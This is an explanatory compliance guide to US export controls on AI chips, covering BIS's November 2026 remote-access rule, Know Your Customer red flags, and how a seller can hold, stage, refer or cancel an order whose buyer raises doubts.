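# AI chip sales with unresolved export risk: holding orders, staging deliveries, consulting regulators and cancelling

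## How an AI chip sale becomes an export risk

AI chips are processors for the heavy parallel calculation used to train and run AI models. Buyers mostly install them in data centers, often thousands at a time. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for military and civilian AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these restrictions, decides license applications and investigates violations.

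The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods. The EAR still apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to many chips made abroad with US technology, even if the chips have never been in the United States. A sale between two Asian companies can therefore need permission from the US government.

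A seller usually knows its direct buyer but may know very little about the buyer's own customers or where the hardware will be in a year. The legal position can depend on either.

BIS's *Interactive EAR*, the online edition of the regulations, has separate sections on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so a server can need new permission without crossing a border. Technology and source code can also be subject to a "deemed export", which SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, describes as disclosure to a foreign national inside the United States. Deemed exports matter little for a sale of hardware.

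A license is BIS's permission for a transaction, and it often comes with conditions. The end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses the goods, such as a data center operator but not a freight forwarder. A company that rents computing time from the operator receives no goods, and much of the recent law concerns how to treat such companies.

Below, a "restricted company" is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others.

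### One order, from designer to remote user

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders a hundred servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry (a contract manufacturer) fabricates it, and another firm packages and tests it. The foundry and the packaging firm can refuse the work, and sometimes must, because BIS requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. This rule targets unfamiliar designers, particularly Chinese companies that have their own chips made abroad, so it is unlikely to delay an order for Nvidia hardware.

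The chips then go to a server maker, which may sell the finished machines through a distributor. Nvidia can decline to supply the server maker, and the server maker or the distributor can decline to ship. Whoever sends the servers out of the United States is the exporter. If a distributor in Singapore sends them on to Malaysia, it is a reexporter and needs its own legal basis. Much depends on what each company knows, and "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. A distributor that strongly suspects the truth about a sale is not excused by the server maker's lack of suspicion.

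BIS can deny a license or send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for specified items, customers or uses. The host country may also impose its own controls. *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* (Wong) reported that Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for high-performance US AI chips entering or leaving the country. The exit permit is more useful against smuggling because it gives Malaysian officials a reason to stop a server that arrived lawfully but is being sent elsewhere.

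Once the servers are running, the seller has lost most of its leverage. The operator decides who gets an account and can refuse a customer, cap its usage or cut it off. Often a reseller stands between the operator and the remote user, renting capacity in bulk and subletting it. Most of a seller's difficulties arise because the people best able to stop the order act before anyone has used the chips, while the operator, who can see how they are used, acts last.

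### Chips that move and chips that stay

Diversion means moving chips to a user, place or use that the export rules forbid. In the Malaysian example, someone unbolts the servers and sends them to China, or the cloud company is a shell and the servers never reach the data center. Diversion leaves physical traces, such as an empty rack, a warehouse address or a serial number in the wrong country.

A restricted company can rent servers containing AI chips and use them over a network, which lawyers call remote access. The servers stay at the location listed in the paperwork, so an inspector will find all of them and see no sign of the rental. To detect it, a seller has to check who the operator's customers are and who owns them.

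Until November 2026 it was unclear whether renting was even forbidden. BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries in October 2023 where the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether that phrase covered computing sold as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. Restricted companies acted accordingly and rented capacity in Southeast Asia. It was never entirely safe ground, though. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data center that trains AI models for Chinese companies is a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. (A red flag is an abnormal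 circumstance suggesting that goods may go to a forbidden user, place or use.)

BIS now claims that the 2023 wording always covered renting. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency considers chips to be "for" a restricted company if that company buys them directly or indirectly, or if it remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule under this reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if it already had that authority. The objection looks strong, but a seller reviewing old orders cannot assume that a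 court will agree with it.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once. Its details may change because BIS is collecting public comments until 19 January 2027.

Its central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are destined for a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. The National Law Review (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 95 eight-chip H100 servers, so the Malaysian order would cross it if a Chinese company rented all 100 servers.

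Several features make the control wider than the number suggests:

- It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, and BIS offers no license exceptions. A US facility falls outside it, because chips installed there have not been exported.
- Capacity counts across "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as one pool. An operator cannot escape by dividing a restricted customer's capacity between two such buildings.
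- Indirect access counts, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a reseller in the middle changes nothing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company.
- A later change of use counts. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and then begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold needs BIS authorization first, even if it took no part in the original export. The seller has to warn the recipient of this when it ships without a license.

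The one exception is for computing that serves only commercial recommender systems (software that ranks or suggests products and content), and it comes with a reporting requirement.

Under the section, BIS also expects the seller to find out how a data center operator checks its customers, including whether restricted parties own or control any of them. If the operator cannot or will not provide this information, that is a red flag the seller must resolve before going ahead.

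A seller has to check even a small data center against both section 744.24 and the older "for an entity" control. If a data center with 300 H100 chips, well under the section 744.24 threshold, rents all of them to a restricted Chinese company, section 744.24 does not apply. On BIS's reading, the older control does, because the restricted company uses more than half of the capacity.

The second part of the rule covers destinations and mainly addresses diversion. BIS restored license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to those five countries are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the seller must then file monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. If the Malaysian cloud company is locally owned, the order needs a license regardless of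 who rents the servers.

Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is one of the new license destinations. Holland & Knight lists it, with an exception for preapproved entities, while Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) name only the other five. An earlier BIS rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), explains most of the difference. It took effect on 10 July 2026 and moved the UAE into a more favored country group, but kept the license requirement for advanced chips except where the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all end users are UAE government bodies or approved companies. The requirement therefore predates the November rule. That rule probably restated it because BIS was replacing the worldwide license requirement on which the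 July rule had partly relied, and Holland & Knight probably counted the restatement as new.

In practice, a seller should still treat a sale to an unapproved UAE buyer as needing a license. Under the July text, approval does not override the EAR's controls on end use and end users in part 744, which include § 744.24. An approved operator in Abu Dhabi is therefore still subject to that section if it rents capacity above the threshold to a Chinese company.

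Finally, the rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses worldwide, sorted countries into tiers with different allowances, and controlled the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Accounts of the law from early 2025 often describe the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions and approval scheme for data centers as available. BIS has now removed most of these, but it kept an exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

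### How many chips go astray

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the US tightened its China controls. Nobody has a good figure for how many of those chips moved on to China, how many stayed and served Chinese tenants, and how many met ordinary local demand, and import data alone cannot separate the three.

A&O Shearman report that BIS considers the risk of diversion through the five newly added countries unacceptable, but that judgment does not measure how many chips are diverted. Wong cites a Wall Street Journal report of June 2025 that Chinese companies had found ways around the US curbs, some of them through Southeast Asia. In the same month, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was examining reports that a Chinese company in Malaysia was training language models on servers with Nvidia chips. If so, the chips would have stayed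 in place. A seller cannot tell from any of this how likely a particular order is to go wrong. Criminal cases are firmer evidence about individual schemes, but they cover only what investigators found and could prove, so they show only the minimum amount of diversion.

### What the seller can do

A seller with an unresolved doubt can hold the order until someone has answered a specific question about the buyer, the destination or the use. It can limit the quantity, or deliver in stages, releasing each portion only after the buyer has met set conditions. It can consult BIS by applying for a license or by asking for an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the rules apply to the facts the company describes. It can change the order, for instance by requiring a different installation site or a contract that bars certain tenants. Or it can cancel the sale.

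## What the law permits when a doubt remains

A seller seldom has proof that a buyer will misuse AI chips. More often, it has one odd fact that the buyer has not explained, such as a freight forwarder's address given as the data center's. Whether the seller may then ship depends largely on what it "knows", because some EAR controls, including § 744.24, apply only to a seller with knowledge of the forbidden use.

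*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR contains BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance on how to act under this standard, including six steps and a list of sample red flags. BIS notes that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so skipping a step is probably not a violation in itself. The violation is shipping without a required license. But the steps a seller took or skipped are likely to be the main evidence of what it knew.

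### The six steps

1. Decide whether there are red flags. Many of BIS's examples concern ordinary goods (a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers), but several carry over to AI chips. The buyer may have little business background, turn down routine installation, or name a forwarding firm as the final destination. One entry mentions advanced computing items directly: if the seller is unsure who will ultimately own or use them, it has a red flag to resolve, since a seller of such goods would normally know.
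2. If there are red flags, inquire. Without one, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer tells it and has no duty to "go behind" those statements. Once a red flag appears, the seller has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. BIS published a separate list of checks for data center buyers in May 2025.
3. Do not "self-blind". The seller must not cut off information that would normally reach it.
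4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so BIS wants doubts to reach senior people who can judge them.
5. Reevaluate everything after the inquiry. If the seller can explain or justify the red flag, it may go ahead.
6. If there are still reasons for concern, refrain from the transaction, or give BIS the relevant information and wait.

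The list of red flags changes over time. The copy with 29 entries predates the November rule, which also amends part 732. Entry 28, for example, concerns cloud providers that help train models whose weights the EAR controlled until BIS removed that control.

The sixth step applies when a seller has done its checks and still isn't satisfied. The seller can refrain without cancelling the order. It is refraining for as long as it holds the order and ships nothing, and it can return to the fifth step if the buyer produces better evidence.

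The alternative is to send BIS "all the relevant information", normally in a license application. The seller cannot send only the favorable facts, because the EAR prohibit misrepresenting or concealing material facts in the licensing process. Sending the information does not amount to permission, and the seller has to "wait" until BIS answers, because the guidance sets no deadline after which silence counts as consent.

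BIS also gives telephone numbers for companies unsure whether they have come across a red flag. A call might settle that question, but a seller with a real concern should still make the written submission.

The options in step six are to refrain from the sale or to wait. Shipping with extra precautions, such as delivering only part of the order or delivering all of it under a strict contract, is neither.

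### How a red flag becomes knowledge

Under the EAR generally, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the November rule uses the same definition. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* adds that knowledge includes having "reason to know". A seller can therefore "know" that its chips will go to a restricted company without being certain or having been told.

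A red flag alone is not knowledge, but BIS says that a seller that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". The risk comes from the seller's own records. If they show that it noticed the forwarder's address, asked about it, received an evasive answer and shipped anyway, the seller would struggle to argue that it had thought diversion unlikely.

The risk depends on the red flag. Vague delivery dates may only mean that the data center is behind schedule. They are much harder to explain innocently when they come from a new company that offers to pay cash and cannot name a site. BIS does not put a percentage on "high probability", so sellers have to use judgment. Two careful compliance officers could disagree about the same file.

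The rule against self-blinding removes much of the incentive this standard might give a seller to ask few questions so that it knows less. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the actual end use or destination. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. Employees' knowledge is also attributed to the company, which has a similar effect. If a buyer tells a salesperson over dinner that the servers are for a client in Shenzhen, the company may have knowledge even if its compliance department never hears about it.

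Morrison Foerster describes the test in § 744.24 as what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. Learning of a problem after delivery does not make the earlier export a knowing violation, but it may affect what the seller can do next, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR restricts dealings with goods once a company knows of a violation. If the order goes out in several shipments, each is presumably a separate export, so the seller has to take account of whatever it has learned since the last one.

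Under the EAR's *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside the regulations if its controlled US content is small enough. According to Holland & Knight, Note 2 to § 744.24(a)(1) bars companies from relying on those rules if they have reason to know, "at any point in the chain", that someone will use the product in a way the section restricts. A server maker in Taiwan therefore cannot put US chips into its own machine and ignore what it has heard about the final customer.

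The general guidance still leaves a gap. A seller that has seen nothing odd may take the buyer's word, but a data center operator with Chinese tenants can look ordinary, with a real building, on-time payments and servers that stay where they are supposed to be. BIS has addressed this gap for data centers.

### Data centers that will not describe their customer checks

Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1) requires the seller to ask about an operator's customer checks even if nothing looks suspicious. The seller has to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information from the foreign data center", as quoted by Holland & Knight. This is consistent with the general guidance, which lets a seller rely on the buyer's statements only where the EAR contain no express requirement to do more.

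The phrase "be able to provide" matters because a seller that accepts a spoken assurance will have nothing to show BIS later. The National Law Review (2026) advises that BIS expects companies to obtain and keep these records.

Law firms disagree about what happens if the operator cannot or will not answer:

- Holland & Knight reads the note as a presumption. The seller is treated as having knowledge, and the license requirement applies.
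- The National Law Review describes the missing information as a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding.
- Jones Day combines the two. The refusal is a warning sign that, unless the seller resolves it, "presumptively establishes" knowledge.
- Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the same view as Jones Day.

The combined reading is probably right, because it explains how careful lawyers could summarize the same note so differently. Holland & Knight describes what happens if the seller doesn't resolve the red flag, and the National Law Review describes the seller's chance to avoid that outcome.

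The difference matters when an operator has an innocent reason for keeping quiet, such as confidentiality clauses in its customer contracts. If refusal alone established knowledge, the seller would need a license whatever it learned elsewhere. On the combined reading, the seller can still look for other evidence, for instance by asking the largest tenants directly or checking their ownership in company registers. If that evidence settles the question, the seller can go ahead without the operator's full cooperation. The seller may not ship while the question is still open on any of these readings.

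The presumption also leaves the seller worse off than the general guidance would. A seller facing an ordinary red flag can dispute whether the facts pointed to a high probability of forbidden use, but a seller with an unresolved refusal under Note 3 is presumed to have known. The note covers operators that are unable to answer as well as those that are unwilling, so an honest company with poor customer records can cause the same problem as an evasive one. This probably favors large operators with compliance departments.

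The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the information the seller must collect also covers control by persons located in the restricted countries. If a tenant is headquartered in Singapore, has no parent company, and is controlled by an investor who lives in Beijing, the operator would have to disclose that control, but it is unclear whether the tenant counts as a restricted company. Holland & Knight thinks the note reads "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day goes further and describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that persons in those countries own or control. Until BIS clarifies this, a seller would be unwise to treat such a tenant as unrestricted merely because it is headquartered in Singapore.

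### Restricted owners and red flag 29

Ownership also matters under a different set of controls. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a license, and a Military End-User (MEU) List for certain military buyers. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listed party's license requirements to foreign companies it owns. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the ownership threshold is 50 percent, and the shares of several listed owners count together. The rule would therefore cover a buyer in which two listed companies each held 30 percent.

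The Affiliates Rule added red flag 29 to the guidance. Under it, a seller that knows a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner must determine the size of that owner's share. If the seller can't, it must get a license wherever the owner's listing would require one, unless a license exception is available. An ordinary red flag leaves the seller to judge whether the explanation is good enough, but under red flag 29 an unknown percentage has a fixed consequence, much as an unanswered question does under Note 3.

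Red flag 29 is not currently in force. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Dechert notes that the requirements return after that unless BIS acts.

*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, states that the duty under red flag 29 continues despite the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the BIS notice, which suspends the Affiliates Rule's amendments to part 732, where red flag 29 appears. A note beneath the guidance also lists the paragraph as stayed. The advice may be sensible preparation for January 2027, but it doesn't seem to describe current law.

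The suspension doesn't allow a seller to ignore a listed owner. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that existing due diligence duties remain. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* says BIS has returned to its earlier "legally distinct" standard, under which the restrictions generally apply only to the listed party. BIS still expects a seller dealing with an unlisted subsidiary to check for red flags.

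The suspension helps sellers of AI chips less than sellers of most other goods, because a separate control depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore recommends tracing a customer's ultimate owners wherever the customer operates. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises sellers to identify the parent and its headquarters before shipment. If a listed company in Shenzhen owns all of a buyer in Singapore, the headquarters control already applies. Red flag 29 would add more in the example where two listed Chinese companies each own 30 percent of the buyer, because that buyer might have no single ultimate parent.

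### One buyer in three legal positions

Suppose instead that the Malaysian cloud company ordering a hundred H100 servers has an ultimate parent headquartered in the United States. The license requirement for Malaysia then doesn't apply, but § 744.24 still does. The data center is new and has no other AI chips.

In the cleared version of the sale, the company hands over records of its customer checks. Its tenants are regional banks and a software firm, the seller can trace who owns them, and nothing in the file looks odd. Some risk remains because a tenant may have lied or the company may take on different customers next year.

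In the unresolved version, a reseller in Singapore has booked all hundred servers. The cloud company refuses to disclose the reseller's owners or customers.

In the license-required version, the seller learns that the reseller's parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. A hundred servers exceed the threshold in § 744.24, so the seller now knows that the sale requires a license. An order from a locally owned cloud company would also require one.

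| Measure | Cleared, with some risk left | Red flag unexplained | License required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the full order | Yes | No | Only with a license, and within its conditions |
| Ship a smaller quantity | Yes, by choice | No, unless the change removes the doubt | Only with a license |
| Deliver in stages | Yes, taking account of new facts each time | Not until the seller has an explanation | Only with a license |
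| Hold the order | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes | Yes, while BIS decides |
| Consult BIS | Possible, but seldom necessary | Yes, as the alternative to refraining | The seller must apply if it wants to ship |
| Change the site, tenants or terms | Yes, if the buyer agrees | Yes, but the change has to answer the doubt | Yes, if the new order really needs no license |
| Cancel | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes | Yes |

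The cleared sale leaves the seller the most freedom, but the seller still has duties. It must warn the cloud company in writing about later changes of use. It must also report to BIS monthly, by the first business day of the following month, with details that include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity. BIS does not require certainty about the buyer's future conduct. A seller that remains uneasy can deliver in stages or ask for audit rights, but these are commercial decisions, and the guidance doesn't require them.

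Because the reseller is unidentified, the seller should focus on the question the cloud company has refused to answer. The seller might approach the reseller directly, or ask the cloud company to replace the reseller with tenants it can identify. A signed promise that no Chinese company will use the servers would add little, because the signer is the one refusing to disclose the customers.

If a sale needs a license, further inquiry can remove the requirement only if it shows that the seller had the facts wrong, but good evidence may help the application. BIS reviews applications case by case, both under § 744.24 and for the five newly controlled countries. The National Law Review reports that, for those countries, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far the country cooperates on enforcement. According to Katten,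 a direct sale to a restricted company faces a presumption of denial, apart from a narrow route for lower-performance chips going to China or Macau.

An order can both need a license and have an unexplained red flag. If the locally owned version of the cloud company also conceals its reseller's customers, the seller must try to resolve that doubt while it prepares the license application, and tell BIS about whatever it cannot resolve.

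If the Shenzhen company used the servers only to rank products in an online shop, the commercial recommender exception may let the seller file the required information with BIS instead of seeking a license under § 744.24. Katten warns that a system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. The firm also found that BIS's introductory explanation is inconsistent with the rule itself. The explanation suggests that operators serving recommender systems need a license after 90days, but the regulation exempts them. Katten advises confirming that the exception is available before relying on it. Even if it is, the older "for an entity" control would still apply on BIS's reading.

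Two transitional provisions are easy to read too broadly. Goods already in transit on 19 November 2026 could continue under the earlier license-free treatment if they qualified and arrived within 30 days. This does not cover an order that was still in the seller's warehouse. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows 90 days for data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold to obtain a license if they want to continue. That period applies to the operator's existing services, and BIS does not describe it as permission for a seller to send the same operator more chips.

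### Shipping less while a red flag stands

Suppose the seller in the unresolved case proposes to ship 50 servers now and keep the other 50 until the cloud company identifies the reseller's customers. If the reseller turns out to be a front for a Chinese company, only half of the chips will have reached that company. This is a reasonable way to limit harm, but the law doesn't appear to allow it.

The main obstacle to staging deliveries is that the legal test of knowledge doesn't depend on quantity. If the seller is aware of a high probability that the servers are for a forbidden use, and that use needs a license, shipping even one server is a violation. Without that awareness, shipping the full order would be as lawful as shipping half of it. Sending fewer servers reduces the damage from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

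The threshold in § 744.24 measures the computing power that the data center gives restricted companies, not the size of a shipment. Although 50 H100 servers fall well below the threshold, delivering them first does not necessarily avoid the restriction, because the section also covers a data center that *will* provide access above the threshold. The seller plans to install another 50 servers at the same site, all for the same unidentified customers.

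The data center has no other AI chips, so a permanent cut to 50 servers would keep it from exceeding the threshold whoever its tenants were, provided it also has no links to other sites. The doubt about who is behind the reseller would still matter under the older "for an entity" control. On BIS's reading, that control would still apply if a single Chinese company were behind the reseller, because that company would be using all of the capacity.

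Reducing an order doesn't necessarily help when its size was the red flag. If a buyer orders more servers than its building can power, the seller could cut the order to fit the building, but it still wouldn't know where the buyer had meant to put the rest. The buyer may have a second building under construction, in which case documents can settle the matter and the full order may be fine. If the buyer has no explanation, its plans for the smaller order are doubtful too.

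A partial shipment is easiest to justify when an order contains two separate sales. Suppose the cloud company wants 70 servers for the reseller at one site and 30 for its US parent's own use at another, with no link between the two. If the seller can independently verify the second site and its users, the doubt about the reseller may not extend to those 30 servers. But the guidance refers to refraining from "the transaction" without explaining whether that means the whole order or each shipment. The seller would be safer writing a separate order for the 30 servers, with its own checks, or asking BIS first. Separate paperwork would not be enough if the cloud company could simply move the servers to the reseller's site, or if its refusal to identify the reseller gave the seller reason to distrust its other answers.

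## Holding an order while the buyer is checked

Sellers usually "refrain" under the sixth step of BIS's guidance by holding the order. While they still have the chips, they can correct a wrong first impression of the buyer.

BIS explains when a seller should refrain from a transaction but leaves each company to decide how to hold an order. A workable procedure has to specify what triggers a hold, where it takes effect, whom it covers, who can lift it and when it ends.

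### Setting up the hold

Suppose an employee of the server maker is entering the Malaysian cloud company's order for a hundred H100 servers and notices that the installation address belongs to a freight forwarder. The server maker should hold the order. It should also hold an order when an operator fails to describe how it checks its customers.

The employee then writes down the question they need to answer during the hold. It needs to be specific, such as "in which building will these servers run, and who controls it?", because nobody can resolve "concerns about the customer". BIS lists five kinds of fact that determine a seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. If a doubt fits none of these, it is probably still too vague.

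The seller can stop the order at several points:

- At order entry, the seller has not yet promised anything, so a hold is cheap. It may also know very little about the buyer.
- At allocation, the seller assigns particular chips or servers to particular customers. It can give the held units to someone else, but the buyer may then lose its place in the queue.
- At the warehouse, the servers are ready to go. The block should be in the shipping system, since an email to the warehouse manager is easy to miss.
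- Once a distributor owns the servers, the manufacturer can only ask it to wait, unless their contract gives the manufacturer more power.

An early hold should also block all the later steps, including moving the servers to a port to save a week while the checks continue. The passage of General Prohibition 10 quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* covers storing, transporting, forwarding and financing goods as well as selling them, if the company knows that a violation is about to occur or that someone intends one, so a seller whose checks turn out badly will want the servers in its own building.

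The hold must also apply to the seller's subsidiaries. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip production equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. According to Novruz (2026), in *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*, the company shipped equipment to SMIC without licenses 56 times in 2021 and 2022 through its South Korean subsidiary, after the US had put SMIC on the Entity List. The goods were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was the legal maximum of twice that. The case involved missing licenses rather than a failed hold, but a hold can fail the same way if headquarters stops an order and a subsidiary can still fill it.

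Which orders the seller should hold depends on what is in doubt. If nobody can establish who owns the cloud company, the seller should hold every order from that company, its parent and its sister companies. If the doubt concerns one reseller, the seller should also check whether that reseller appears in other customers' orders. The seller should at least tell distributors that they may not fill the held order from their own stock.

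Someone outside the sales team should decide when to lift the hold, and that person's pay should not depend on the order. A second signature makes sense for an order of this size. The file should show who raised the doubt, what they asked, what the buyer supplied, who made the decision and why. The EAR's definition of knowledge, also quoted by Arnold & Porter, allows BIS to infer awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". A seller that released the order without written reasons would find it hard to rebut that inference.

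Finally, the hold needs an end date. The guidance sets none, so the seller has to choose one, perhaps two weeks for the buyer's first answer and an extension if the buyer has produced something useful. By the end date the seller should do one of three things:

- Release the order, if the evidence explains the red flag.
- Refer the matter to BIS, if the red flag remains and the seller still wants the sale. In its January 2025 rule on chip foundries, BIS (2025) advises companies in this position to request an advisory opinion or apply for a license.
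- Refuse the order. The seller may also refuse the customer's future orders, as Nvidia did when it put the Singapore data center operator Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

If the buyer has not answered by the end date, the seller should refer or refuse the order.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

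The best available checklist is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). It lists 11 red flags, seven recommended checks and information to request from the buyer. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that many of the red flags, such as a missing website or a virtual office, will be familiar to chip companies, while others are specific to AI chips. Arnold & Porter read the guidance as an attempt to get companies to do more voluntary checking under the threat of enforcement.

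The checks are voluntary, but a seller would be unwise to skip them. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* finds that many recent smuggling schemes, as prosecutors describe them, involved red flags from this list. The firm expects BIS and the Justice Department to assume that companies will recognize these red flags. Most of the cases below are still allegations.

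BIS recommends checking when the buyer incorporated and whether it bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. A registry extract shows that the company exists and how old it is. Morrison Foerster describes a case in which the defendants formed their California company, ALX Solutions, 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips they allegedly exported.

These red flags apply to many honest companies. One covers customers that never received advanced chips from abroad before October 2022, and another covers customers that did but have received many more since. Together they probably describe most of the companies that have built AI data centers during the recent boom. A smuggler can also avoid them by buying an old company. The buyer's line of business is usually more informative. Prosecutors allege that another group ordered AI chips through a Florida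 company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

A shareholder register shows who formally owns the buyer on a given date, but it may not show that a shareholder is holding the shares for someone else. BIS reports "persistent efforts" to evade the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A buyer's refusal to identify its parent's headquarters is a red flag on the May 2025 list.

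Payment records are a useful cross-check, though none of the 11 red flags covers who pays. The ALX defendants allegedly received about $1 million from a company in China that did not appear in the shipping documents, and the Janford defendants allegedly received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. An unexpected payer can be innocent, such as a leasing company that finances the servers. A front company can also pay from a local bank account, so a normal-looking payment does little to show that the buyer is legitimate.

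**End-use statements.** BIS advises sellers to get a signed certificate that names all parties to the transaction and describes the intended use. The certificate proves what the buyer claimed and who signed it. It can deter a company with something to lose from lying, but it isn't independent evidence that the claim is true. In the Janford case, prosecutors allege that the defendants created fake contracts to make the chips appear to be for users in Malaysia and Thailand. The seller can test a contract by contacting the named user, using contact details that did not come from the buyer.

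BIS's suggested wording for cloud providers also needs updating. The provider attests that it does not give restricted companies access to advanced chips *for training AI models*, but section 744.24 is not limited to training. A provider could truthfully sign the 2025 wording while renting a Chinese company enough servers to exceed the threshold, as long as that company only ran finished models. The related red flag is also too narrow now, because it covers users headquartered in China but not in the other restricted countries.

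The May 2025 list includes deliveries to homes, virtual offices, freight forwarders and addresses similar to those of parties on US restricted lists. The seller should ask for both the delivery address and the installation address, because confirming the delivery address shows only where the goods will go first. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* reports that a federal indictment alleges the owner of Earthmade Computer sent servers to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and then reshipped them to China.

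A US address is not necessarily safer. Morrison Foerster describes Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, in which a network allegedly used straw purchasers (buyers acting for someone else), had chips delivered to US warehouses, and there replaced the manufacturer's labels with a fictitious brand and described the goods as "adapters". The original seller may have thought it was making a domestic sale. But an honest buyer can also share an office tower with a listed company or use a forwarder for an ordinary delivery, so the seller needs to know whether the buyer can name a real installation site.

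**Power, cooling and space.** BIS advises asking the data center for a written attestation that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. The attestation is some of the best evidence a seller can get before shipment, because electrical capacity is hard to fake and third parties can confirm it. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so the Malaysian order needs about a megawatt, not counting cooling. If the data center lacks that much power, the buyer has not explained where the servers will run.

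Enough power doesn't prove that these servers will go into the building, since the buyer could show the same utility contract to three sellers. It also doesn't show who will use them. BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers, but that figure is now a poor guide to the remote access risk. The Malaysian order, at about one megawatt, is large enough to exceed the threshold in § 744.24. A seller that closely examines only the largest sites would miss many data centers that could exceed that threshold.

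BIS describes a site visit by the supplier, or confirmation by an independent certified auditor, as best practice. Before shipment, a visitor can confirm that the building exists, that the buyer has the right to use it, and that the racks and cooling are ready. The visit can't show where the servers will end up, so their location needs separate checks after delivery.

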